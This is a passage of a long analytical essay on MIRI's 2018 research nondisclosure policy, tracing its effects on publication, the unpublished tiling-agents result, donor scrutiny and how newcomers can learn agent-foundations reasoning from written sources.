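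This argument is probably right about the new research directions. MIRI released their themes but not the detailed reasoning that might have shown why these approaches were promising. But most of the problems in agent foundations, and many of the reasons for working on them, were already public in 2018. The decision to explain less therefore probably limited what newcomers could learn about the older framings more than the nondisclosure rule did, though the rule probably had the greater effect on what they could learn about new ones.

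MIRI still wanted people to understand its outlook, but it relied heavily on personal contact. Soares wrote that many people who eventually found MIRI convincing had at first thought its ideas weird or wrong, and took months or years to change their minds. He suggested that potential recruits read several books, attend workshops or just spend time with people in or near MIRI. He also suspected that the announcement failed to get some key points across, because readers of earlier drafts had missed them. He had lengthened the post to clarify as much as he could, but said he had to get back to research.

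### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, and listed five:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, partly because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would do less to speed up the work of outside researchers by sharing useful ideas as they arose.
- It would get fewer scientific ideas and less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere.
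- It would have more trouble raising money, since donors would see less of the work they were paying for.
- Keeping secrets would create social costs and practical overhead.

MIRI planned to reduce the recruitment problem through workshops, internships and direct contact with programmers. Soares was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, because he thought they gained little from MIRI's early ideas. He expected MIRI to suffer the other three drawbacks in full, and they were why it had not applied such a policy to most of its research years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

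In return, MIRI expected faster research and more control over what happened to its results. It could decide later which findings people should develop further, and whether to share each one with the public, with another closed safety group, or only with people it trusted to handle it carefully. Soares accepted that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, but he thought MIRI could better choose when and with whom to share them once it understood the research more fully.

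Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for an AI research group to adopt a nondisclosure policy, if only because it would produce data on the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

Soares's list includes researchers MIRI might hire and researchers already working elsewhere, but it omits an important group, people who were still deciding what to study. In his comment on Bensinger's post, Hobson pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would probably be reading its work now, to find out whether they were capable of it and to start thinking along the right lines. MIRI could use a workshop to assess a programmer who already wanted a job, but a student who had never met its staff would have only the written material.

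## Effects of the policy on outsiders

Anyone who depended on MIRI's papers had fewer new ones to read after 2018. The number had already been falling for three years, so the policy can explain only part of the decline.

### Counting the papers

MIRI's publication list usually places a paper in the year it first appeared, even if a journal accepted it later. The table counts the entries in three ways. The core count covers papers mainly about logical uncertainty and world-models, decision theory, self-reference and trust in successors, or an agent's place in its world. The wider count adds other technical work on aligning AI, such as papers on learning human values or on systems that accept correction. Both leave out forecasting, history and general essays about AI, and neither counts a shortened version of a paper separately.

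| Year | All entries | Wider count | Core count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| 2015 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 2016 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| 2017 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIRI averaged seven core papers a year from 2014 to 2017, but published only three in total from 2019 to 2023. The wider count fell from almost ten a year to just over one. Some papers are hard to classify, but reclassifying a few would still leave a steep decline.

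The policy is hard to blame for the drop in the core count, which had already gone from ten in 2015 to three in 2017 and then to none when MIRI announced the policy in late November 2018. The early figures may also be unusually high. One long-time reader recalled that MIRI had written up many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a research field suddenly formed around them, and that hardly anyone read them or built on them.

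The papers' authorship explains more. Nate Soares traced the new research directions to ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. Of the 28 core papers from 2014 to 2017, 21 have at least one of these three as an author, and none of the three later core papers does. MIRI shifted much of its effort to the new programme in 2017, so its agent foundations papers would probably have dwindled even without secrecy. The policy ensured that papers from the new programme did not replace them.

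### What still came out

The paper counts also understate MIRI's public output, because its researchers often released their biggest ideas as posts or talks. One major series or framework became available to readers in 2018, two in 2020 and one in 2021.

The 2018 entry is *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first released as slides and blog posts. MIRI's *Revisions* page, which tracks changes to its papers, dates the paper version to February 2019 and lists new versions in August and October 2020.

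In its end-of-year review, MIRI (2020) named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public research that year. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. A standard Bayesian reasoner assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, which an agent smaller than its world can't expect. Kosoy hoped the framework would let researchers apply learning theory to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. MIRI's list of papers never included infra-Bayesianism, so the table doesn't either.

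Cartesian frames are Garrabrant's attempt to deal with the blurred boundary between an agent and its world. The usual model assumes that an agent and an environment persist over time and exchange inputs and outputs through a fixed channel. Garrabrant treats this boundary as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation. He looks for versions of "subagent" and of order in time that still work when the division is only approximate. His 2021 paper on finite factored sets addressed how to infer order in time. MIRI recommended the edited transcript of a talk as the best starting point for most readers.

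Some of the public work was explanation. In MIRI's 2020 review, Demski chose four of his own write-ups and commented on why they mattered. He thought three of them pointed to an important shift in perspective in agent foundations, though he had not yet tied everything together. He said one of these could be read as merely an explanation of logical induction, which was then four years old. So at least one researcher was still writing a good deal of exposition two years after MIRI had encouraged its staff to make it a secondary priority.

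MIRI warned in the same review that its public work was unrepresentative. Most of its other research, including research outside the programme it had begun in 2017, was also nondisclosed by default. Papers then stopped appearing altogether. On MIRI's blog, the next entry under "Papers" after the talk on finite factored sets is a research agenda on AI governance.

### The tiling solution that never appeared

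The solution to the original tiling agents problem, which Soares promised to write up in 2018, is one result whose later history can be traced.

The problem is about machines that build or become other machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe:

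$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)\;\rightarrow\;\text{Safe}(a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble with the five-dollar bill, rules this out. An agent that proved the guarantee for every action could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, so an agent whose reasoning is sound can't have the guarantee. The agent could give its successor weaker axioms that it can vouch for, but that successor would then need a still weaker successor, and so on.

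Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it, but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. A full solution would therefore have interested anyone working on the 2014 agenda.

The paper does not seem to have appeared. MIRI's list of publications, which runs to 2025, has no tiling paper by Soares after his announcement. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts on the subject, has 16 entries from 2013 to 2025, and the last one by Soares is from January 2015. Demski surveyed progress on tiling in *Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 post for people who might join him. He described results based on reflective oracles and on logical induction, including a limited one by Sam Eisenstat, but no solution by Soares.

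The best evidence is *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a later technical paper co-written by someone who had been at MIRI during the relevant years. The paper cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft for the logical version of the problem and says that it faced serious obstacles, but does not mention that anybody had overcome them in 2018.

They work on a different version, in which agents weigh probabilities and don't need proofs. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents of this kind. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy π in advance, meaning a rule for what to do after every possible observation. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is a policy eff(π) that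 produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world rewards agents only for their behaviour, then

$$E(u\mid\pi)=E\big(u\mid \text{eff}(\pi)\big)$$

where u is how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. Self-modification gains the agent nothing, so it has no reason to prefer it.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. An agent that decides everything at once has no later self to trust, while an agent that chooses one action at a time has one but can fail to coordinate with it. In their example, someone offers an agent a red button and a green button, wipes its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. Their theorem for this second kind of agent has to assume that such traps don't occur, which is close to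 assuming that the agent is right to trust itself.

If research on tiling has moved to agents that reason with probabilities, a solution for agents that reason by proof may no longer be worth much, or it could contain the idea that the newer work lacks. Only people who have seen the solution can tell which. In May 2025 James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* showed how a program might get basic tiling by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, without proving safety directly. Payor noted that somebody had suggested the idea 13 years earlier, and asked readers for references to related work. Only a small circle of people could have told him whether Soares had already found the same approach.

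Another unpublished result had better luck. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues write up what appears to be the Bayesian version of logical induction that MIRI mentioned in its review of 2018, and credit it to Eisenstat. A logical inductor has a list of prices each day, and the Bayesian reasoner treats tomorrow's list as something it will observe. Its probability for a claim φ today has to equal the average of the probabilities it might adopt tomorrow:

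$$P_{n-1}(\varphi)=\sum_{Q}P_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's list is }Q)\;Q[\varphi]$$

They also explain that the construction is flawed because the reasoner can satisfy the equation by being completely certain that no price will change, which is absurd, since prices do change. MIRI had called the construction "arguably cheating" but gave little reason. Outsiders got an explanation more than six years later because Demski knew about the construction and was still working on the subject.

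Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on tiling, and that there were "many unpublished results and ideas", which could easily be lost. Some of these were his own, including research from an earlier summer with Martín Soto. He wanted collaborators partly to get a few people up to speed. He thought so few people worked on the theory partly because it was far from practical advice and because advanced AI was expected to arrive soon.

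The forum index also suggests that secrecy was only one cause of the silence. It has only one entry, from March 2023, between August 2018 and August 2024. But it also has a gap from July 2015 to June 2018, before MIRI had the policy.

### Judging work that nobody could see

A donor who wrote a yearly review of AI safety organisations tried to compare each group's research with its budget. This was difficult for MIRI in the 2019 edition because most of its research was hidden. MIRI had spent about $6 million that year and planned to spend $6.8 million the next. Among the work that was available to read, the donor admired *Risks from Learned Optimization* and found the proof in a paper by Kosoy hard to follow.

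The donor accepted that some alignment research might be dangerous to publish and did not want funders to push researchers into releasing it too soon. But a group that publishes little may have produced nothing, may enjoy believing it has exciting secrets, or may be hiding something bad. MIRI's researchers were clearly intelligent, but talented people have often spent years in isolation on work that turned out to be pointless. The donor also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to people considering joining it. Even MIRI's admission that 2019 had gone more slowly than expected did not help the donor much in judging its progress, because organisations differ widely in how optimistically they describe themselves.

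A researcher whose work MIRI funded replied that the policy had no direct effect on them. They published the vast majority of their research, and what they held back was mostly early, undeveloped ideas. They thought a donor could fairly judge MIRI on its public output alone, much as one can judge a charity by its achievements without asking how much it spends on management.

Another commenter doubted that MIRI had lost much outside scrutiny through secrecy, because most of academia and industry had ignored its open research. Christiano and a few others had engaged with it, and some of them had basically said they did not see why it would work. This commenter had supported MIRI for years because of its general outlook and had found its papers confusing until *Embedded Agency* explained what guided them. MIRI had also kept logical induction private for almost six months while deciding whether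 to release it, so its silence had hidden a real result before. The commenter still hoped MIRI would write up a few clear results over the next few years, such as the tiling solution.

Someone else objected that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's work and made a large grant because of logical induction. This is a good objection, since it shows that outside scrutiny had mattered at least once. Dewey and Christiano had also assessed logical induction before MIRI released it. A similar confidential review of the new research directions could have answered the donor's worst suspicions without making anything public.

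MIRI had expected the policy to make fundraising harder, but any such effect is hard to find. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 and just over $7.4 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Its largest supporters evidently did not need to see papers, though it might have raised even more by publishing.

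### The programme that failed

In December 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new research directions as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It had moved too slowly for the time they thought was left before people built human-level AI.

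Soares was not sure whether it had failed because his team had carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Another group might succeed if the team had made avoidable mistakes, but nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not judge which explanation was right, because they knew only the three broad themes that MIRI had announced in 2018.

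MIRI did publish some lessons about how to work. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quieter, more rural places and lived with colleagues. They found that research went faster there and that they changed course more readily. These observations might help someone organise a research group, but someone trying to design an alternative to current machine learning would not learn from them which designs MIRI had tried or where those designs failed.

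One writer on an effective altruism forum complained that nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried in some areas or what had come of it. Yudkowsky had labelled some papers on accepting correction as failures, but the writer knew of no detailed post-mortem by him or by MIRI. The writer said this left other people either to repeat MIRI's mistakes or to take its conclusions on trust. The writer also suspected that newcomers were keeping unusual ideas to themselves because they imagined that MIRI had already tried them in secret and given up. This suspicion is plausible, but it rests on one person's impression, and it is hard to count people who never voice their ideas.

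A research programme may still be unsafe to describe after it fails. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory in 2020, and some staff were trying to rescue the research, so the original reasons for secrecy still applied. These reasons would have weakened as that hope faded. In 2025, a MIRI employee listing what past donations had paid for included a "2020/2021 research push" that had not succeeded, but said nothing more about it.

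A reader had asked the employee for a concrete list of MIRI's output and spending, and suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the hours of work, the general type of project and whether it was still going. The employee thought people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld out of fear of speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI didn't publish complete lists mainly because it wanted to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted a clearly specified product should give it less money. This is a reasonable answer to donors, but researchers needed the information to avoid dead ends.

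### Confidentiality on a later project

MIRI's concern about secrecy continued after 2020. A member of a later team that worked with Soares said the team had kept its research private because it believed Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful both for alignment and for building more capable AI. The team worried that if it discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through them to OpenAI.

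Looking back, the team member thought there had not been enough evidence for this and that the team should have shared more. The member offered some very rough numbers. There was perhaps a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, the chance of it spreading was about 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if it talked to many people but did not publish. Multiplying these gives

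$$0.15\times0.15\approx2\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad0.15\times0.50=7.5\%$$

Earlier, when the member thought the chance of usefulness was 45%, the range would have been about 7% to 22.5%. At those odds, an inexperienced team with a small chance of success could easily do more harm than good. The member admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. Because the calculation depends heavily on a number nobody knew how to estimate, a sensible person could have used the calculation to defend either choice.

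The team also seems to have been unsure what it had agreed to. The member first wrote that keeping Soares's ideas private was a condition of working with him, then added that Soares had demanded this only in a couple of cases. Soares replied that the team's obligations were to the colleague who had made the agreement with him, and to that colleague's judgement. He said he had tried several times to tell the whole team this, but had perhaps not succeeded. Taylor and Soares similarly disagreed about what MIRI's staff could ask each other in 2017. People who are unsure what a confidentiality rule covers are safest saying less than it allows, so the rule can suppress conversations its author never meant to prevent. Another commenter had heard that MIRI's norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways".

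### Policy, pivot or pessimism

Several changes at MIRI over these years could each have reduced what outsiders learned. MIRI moved its effort to the new research directions in 2017, adopted the policy in 2018, and in 2020 dispersed from Berkeley and gave up on much of the new programme. Some staff left because the next phase did not suit them. No comparable organisation went through the same changes without the secrecy, so any estimate of the policy's effect has to rely mostly on the timing of events and the differences between MIRI's own lines of research.

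The move to new research directions best explains the drop in agent foundations papers up to 2018, since it coincided with the drop and involved the authors whose output fell. Informal secrecy may have contributed, since by Taylor's account MIRI had become much more guarded by 2017. The pandemic is an unlikely cause, because MIRI's researchers reported working better in 2020 and two of MIRI's major public frameworks appeared that year.

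Pessimism probably affected publication most after 2021. *Embedded Agency*, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets were all published under the policy, so the policy alone can't explain why MIRI listed no papers of any kind in 2022 or 2023. By then MIRI's leaders had no overall plan for solving alignment and saw no line of research, including their own, as promising enough to concentrate on. An employee said around that time that Garrabrant, Demski and others were still working on the problems. They may have been writing less, or writing in places that MIRI does not list.

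Comparing public and private research suggests that secrecy itself limited what outsiders could learn. Garrabrant and Kosoy's readers received definitions, theorems and some idea of why they mattered. The new research directions absorbed much of MIRI's effort for more than three years, but outsiders learned only three themes and a verdict on the work. However, the public and private projects also differed in other ways. Researchers held back whatever seemed most likely to help people build powerful AI, and an engineering programme that keeps changing is harder to write up than a theorem even when nobody objects to publication.

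The strongest evidence that outsiders lost something under the policy concerns records of failed research. MIRI said it was withholding the technical details because of the policy. It later judged the programme a failure but could not say which of three causes was responsible. An account of the attempts might have let outsiders narrow down the cause. Scientists generally neglect to publish failures, so MIRI might not have written a full account even without the policy. But the policy also prevented researchers from sharing news of failed approaches informally, as scientists usually do through visits, talks and conversations with colleagues elsewhere.

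The tiling solution is the only clear case of a lost result. It almost certainly remained unpublished, but no outsider has been able to check whether it was correct, let alone important. Soares gave a reason other than secrecy for the delay, so the decision to spend less effort on exposition is more to blame than the rule about disclosure. The private programme may have produced other useful results that were never published, but its failure makes it less likely that there were many.

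The argument that the policy kept outsiders from learning MIRI's motives is weaker for agent foundations. People misunderstood those motives in 2016, when MIRI was publishing a dozen papers a year, and *Embedded Agency* gave at least one long-standing supporter a first clear view of them in the same season as the policy. Demski's 2024 post on tiling gives four reasons to care about the problem: to find out when AI systems will preserve their own safety properties, when people can justifiably trust an AI system, when an AI system will leave human decisions alone, and which theories of rational choice are consistent. He could have published most of this at any time without revealing a secret. The loss is clearer for the new research directions, because MIRI never explained publicly why those designs had seemed worth more than three years of work.

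## Whether newcomers can rebuild the motivation from the written record

Demski can explain some of MIRI's unpublished work because he was there when people did it. A student who has never met anyone from MIRI has only the documents. How far these will take the student depends on what counts as success, and three abilities are worth separating:

1. The student can state a problem correctly and explain why the obvious fixes fail.
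2. The student can say why researchers in the field think the problem matters for alignment, in words those researchers would accept. This doesn't require agreeing with them.
3. The student can choose a new problem that those researchers recognise as relevant.

People don't have to acquire these in order. Someone can prove a useful theorem about a problem a mentor suggested without being able to say what it is for. A critic can explain why researchers care about a problem and still think the researchers are wasting their time.

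### Stating the problems

The outside experts who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 mostly described the theorems correctly, and newcomers now have easier explanations than those experts did. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces several of the field's topics to mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. He explains Löb's theorem with two programs that read each other's source code and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

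A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots look as if they would get stuck, since neither seems able to prove anything about the other until the other has proved something about it. In fact they cooperate. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. The programs' own logic can verify this, so

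$$\vdash\ \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

and by Löb's theorem the logic also proves φ. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The theorem that makes another program take the five-dollar bill here gives both players what they want. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided the logic proves only true statements about the programs.

A reader who has followed this can start on one of Levine's open problems. A real program can't search forever, so it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. Levine asks how large that limit must be. Given a proof of □P → P that is *k* symbols long, how long might the shortest proof of P be? He suggests starting with a computer search that takes two simple agents and finds the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

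People with other aims have also taken up some of the technical problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts reflective oracles to agents inside a shared universe in order to build a framework for multi-agent learning. Earlier work had mostly applied these oracles to agents separate from their worlds. Someone could want the new framework without sharing MIRI's worries about alignment, so work on a problem can continue without the reasons that first motivated it.

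### A reader's route through logical uncertainty

Suppose a mathematician reads Levine's survey and wants to know why an alignment researcher would study logical uncertainty. The table lists the main documents she would go through.

| Document | What she learns | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, 2026 | What logical uncertainty is, and why an agent facing an unfamiliar program needs to handle it | Why it matters to an agent that faces no other program |
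| *Logical Induction*, 2016 | An exact criterion and an algorithm that meets it | How the authors arrived at the problem |
| Soares's April 2016 blog post | That respecting logic and respecting frequencies seemed hard to combine | Any link to alignment |
| Soares's comments on the 2016 reviews | That choosing an action is itself a problem of logical uncertainty | How the theorem helps an agent choose |
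| *Embedded Agency*, 2018 | Why actions an agent will not take are so hard to reason about | Why AI safety depends on the answer |

Levine's reason for the subject is that FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, whereas an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need to estimate what that program will do before any proof is available. This is a good reason, but Soares considered a different one central, and it applies even to an agent that is alone in the world. Levine's reason alone would probably lead her to study how programs deal with each other, while Soares's alone would lead her to study what an agent should believe about the results of its own possible actions.

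She is unlikely to find Soares's reason by following citations, because he gave it in a reply to reviews of other papers. If she does find it, she will want to combine it with the theorem, and this is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent takes the five-dollar bill. Once the deductive process has proved this, the statements "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" and "if I take the ten, I get nothing" both follow, since the "if" part of each is false. A logical inductor's prices have to respect that. With A for the bill the agent takes and U for the payoff,

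$$\mathbb{P}_n(A=10\rightarrow U=10)\to 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_n(A=10\rightarrow U=0)\to 1$$

No trader loses money in the long run by holding the wrong opinion about the ten. Conditional probabilities don't obviously help either:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(U=10\wedge A=10)}{\mathbb{P}_n(A=10)}$$

The numerator and denominator of this fraction both go to zero, so she can't work out the ratio from their limits alone. The theorem guarantees good estimates only for the action the agent takes, but the agent has to compare that action with the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant treat this difficulty as a central part of decision theory, so she can at least learn from them that it doesn't come from her own misunderstanding.

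The weakest part of the written case is its last step, explaining why people who train neural networks should care how an ideal agent compares actions. The 2014 agenda offers an analogy with Shannon's chess player, and Soares asserts that systems built like today's would remain too opaque to align. A newcomer can't check either claim the way she can check the proof about FairBot. With the right five documents in the right order, she could reconstruct most of the reason for studying logical uncertainty, but not the reason for preferring it to other safety research.

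She would also need someone to give her the list. One person planning study materials compared learning the field to being given a map of a whole mountain range and told to reach the peaks, with no trails marked.

### Stating why the problems matter

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* is a 2023 dialogue between three people who wanted to strengthen the field. One of them had seen people concentrate on "the puzzles of agency" without being able to link them to AI risk. Another agreed, and suggested first explaining the basic problems of alignment to researchers from other fields, who could then decide for themselves whether agency was a good way to approach those problems.

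A newcomer who can't rebuild the motivation from the written record may still be able to state every problem in *Embedded Agency*. Not knowing why the problems matter becomes an obstacle when the newcomer has to choose between a version of a problem that bears on how AI systems might behave and one that is only more elegant.

Some readers of the dialogue did not see this as a failure. One commenter wanted more people puzzling over agency, arguing that nobody yet knew the right basic concepts and that too much emphasis on particular alignment problems might make everyone think alike. The commenter added that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon had all explored widely before they had their theories. Another compared agent foundations to climate science, where researchers may choose a project because it could help to limit climate change but spend their working days trying to understand the climate.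 This is a fair defence of setting the motive aside during the day, but it doesn't cover someone who never had the motive, since a climate scientist can usually explain how the project relates to climate change.

The dialogue contains one of the shortest cases for the field: most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to, existing theories of agency do little to explain or prevent this, and better theories seem achievable, mainly because few people have spent much time looking for them. A newcomer could learn this argument in a minute, but it supports almost any research on agency and gives no reason to begin with logical uncertainty. One participant also thought nobody had written a good introduction making a common-sense case for such research, let alone one respectable enough for an academic to use to justify a project. Levine's survey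 now does some of this for mathematicians.

Wentworth noticed a similar weakness among people entering alignment research more broadly. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, his 2021 guide for people who want to set their own agenda, says that the most common mistake is probably having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how one's own work would address them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer these questions clearly would get funding, and contrasted them with a "giant pile" of applicants who could not. He was speculating about a fund that had supported him, and most of those applicants probably had other projects in mind. Still, they cared enough about alignment to apply for money, so many of them had evidently read about it without coming away with a reason they could state.

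Readers can also come away with the wrong reasons. In *Part 2*, a post complaining about how LessWrong's users talk about research, one reader listed misreadings they had made themselves. For example, people on the forum often argue that trial and error will fail with powerful AI systems, and a reader can take this as advice to avoid empirical evidence. The writer knew the argument didn't mean this and wanted to warn others.

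The long critical reply to Altair's 2025 post is harder to explain as a misreading. Most of its objections don't depend on what Altair meant by experiments, the point he later clarified. The reply's writer, who does not work on AI safety, found "virtually every post" on LessWrong that tries to explain agent foundations unsatisfying. The writer didn't blame the posts' authors, since there were many of them and they wrote in different styles. A footnote suggests more bluntly that people can't communicate why the field makes sense because it doesn't make sense.

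Insiders can also mistake disagreement for misunderstanding. In another exchange, a researcher told a critic that it was a misconception to think agent foundations was meant to produce a theory of idealised superintelligence. The critic replied that they had been describing the field's method, not its goal, and compared the method to how string theorists study ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. The critic understood the aim but doubted that the method would achieve it, and asked for a prediction about a current or near-future AI system.

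These readers had the posts, and some could state the reasons well enough to reject them. They mostly understood the general case, that people need better concepts of agency before they build powerful agents. The case for particular problems is much harder to find in the posts.

### Choosing new problems

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum 2026) is a recent example of a newcomer's research. Kusum wrote the paper for a fellowship run by PIBBSS, an AI safety programme, with Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar as mentors. It concerns sequences in which only some of the bits follow a rule. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while no program could generate the odd bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this simple pattern. Kusum proved that a predictor with access to a reflective oracle learns it.

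The proof compares the predictor, ξ, with an invented rival. The rival follows the rule on the even bits and copies ξ's own forecasts on the odd ones. Thanks to the oracle, this rival is one of the hypotheses that ξ already takes into account, so ξ can fall behind it only by a fixed amount. The two make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even ones:

$$\sum_{t\ \text{even}}-\log_2\,\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\ \le\ K+C$$

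Here α is the sequence, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the rival in terms of ξ's forecasts, and C is a constant. Each time ξ gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less, it uses up at least one of the K + C bits allowed. If K + C is 100, this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

Researchers in agent foundations would recognise the problem. An agent smaller than its world can model only parts of it at best, which is also why Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism. Kusum cites an earlier paper of Kosoy's on incomplete models, but in the introduction Kusum presents the question purely as one about prediction and does not mention AI safety. The paper shows that a newcomer can do relevant work, but because two mentors were involved, it does not show that a newcomer could have found the problem by reading.

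Wentworth is better evidence of that because he set his own agenda. He was already writing on LessWrong and researching agency when he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried a few things before settling on alignment, and received his first grant in late 2019. He thought someone with his background who knew their goal from the start would need only a few months. With David Lorell, he later asked when two models that make the same predictions must use concepts that translate into each other. Levine describes their answer next to work by Sam Eisenstat, who approached the same question from another direction. Eisenstat had helped develop the Bayesian version of logical induction at MIRI, so at least one experienced researcher in the field found the question worth pursuing.

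In 2018, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, worried about duplicating MIRI's private research. He had started by reading many textbooks that year. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he listed his focus on "catching up" to other thinkers among his mistakes. The table lists these cases beside Altair's.

| Newcomer | Preparation | Contact with others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | A broad technical education, with ideas from biology, economics and physics | Discussion on LessWrong | His own agenda, including the work with Lorell on shared concepts |
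| Turner | Textbooks | A doctoral programme | A PhD on alignment |
| Altair | Mathematics books | "Intensive interactions" with other researchers | Public explanations of the field, but no testable theory by 2025 |
| Kusum | Research on universal prediction and reflective oracles | Two mentors | A theorem about partly predictable sequences |

None of the four is a clean test of reading alone. Even Wentworth, who comes closest, advised newcomers to leave comments with questions and summaries, saying that people often reply and that this helps a lot in absorbing the ideas. He also relied heavily on knowledge from outside the field. He quoted alignment researcher Adam Shimi's observation that people looking for a direction "no one else has tried" usually choose the most obvious one, which everyone has tried. Wentworth's remedy was to use whatever unusual combination of knowledge one already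 has. This may help a newcomer find a new problem, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the motivation came from MIRI's writing and how much the newcomer supplied.

People who read the material and lost interest have little reason to write about it, so the published accounts provide almost no evidence of how often reading conveys the motivation. Even among people who persist, a funder's rejection is ambiguous. One commenter on Wentworth's guide had taken up alignment as an intense hobby alongside a job and a family. The fund that Wentworth recommended rejected the commenter's application, but somebody forwarded it, and a different funder offered a grant a few months later.

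### What Maxwell got from Faraday

Maxwell's reading of Faraday is a well-known case of someone rebuilding another person's way of thinking from writing. In the preface to his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), Maxwell recalled deciding to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read Faraday's *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. By 1856 he had turned Faraday's picture of lines of force into mathematics. The two men began writing to each other only after Maxwell sent Faraday the resulting paper. But Maxwell did have guidance from the physicist William Thomson, who had already given mathematical form to some of Faraday's ideas. Maxwell had asked him in 1854 how to begin.

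Maxwell later explained why Faraday was so useful to read by comparing him with André-Marie Ampère. Maxwell admired Ampère's demonstration of the law of force between electric currents, but suspected that Ampère had discovered the law by some other process and left that process out of his account. Faraday published his failed experiments and crude ideas as well as his successful experiments and finished ideas.

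In these terms, *Logical Induction* is a paper in Ampère's style, while Soares's April 2016 blog post is closer to Faraday's. Wentworth similarly urged newcomers to describe the process that really led to an idea, and to trace their intuitions to their sources without trying to make everything formal. Maxwell's success suggests that a stranger can learn a framing from such writing, but he was one of the best physicists of the century, and many people must have read the same volumes and gained much less. He could also test his equations against experiments, whereas a reader who reconstructs MIRI's reasons can only check them by asking somebody.

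### Thurston's empty field

In the early 1970s William Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, he wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), most mathematicians had left the subject, and he heard that people were advising each other to stay away because he was finishing it off. Thurston thought plenty of interesting work remained.

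He put much of the blame on how he had communicated. He had written his papers in a conventional, forbidding style for readers who already shared his background. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted above all to understand the subject themselves. When he later developed a new approach to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into lectures, notes and students, and many people took it up. Levine draws on the same essay's view that the purpose of the mathematical profession is to advance human understanding.

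Thurston's experience shows that a field can shrink for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and that even correct, celebrated proofs may not teach readers the way of thinking that produced them. But this is his own diagnosis, and he had an advantage over MIRI. Other mathematicians already agreed that his theorems were important, so he had to teach them how he thought but didn't have to persuade them that the subject was worth thinking about.

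### A proof that outlived its experts

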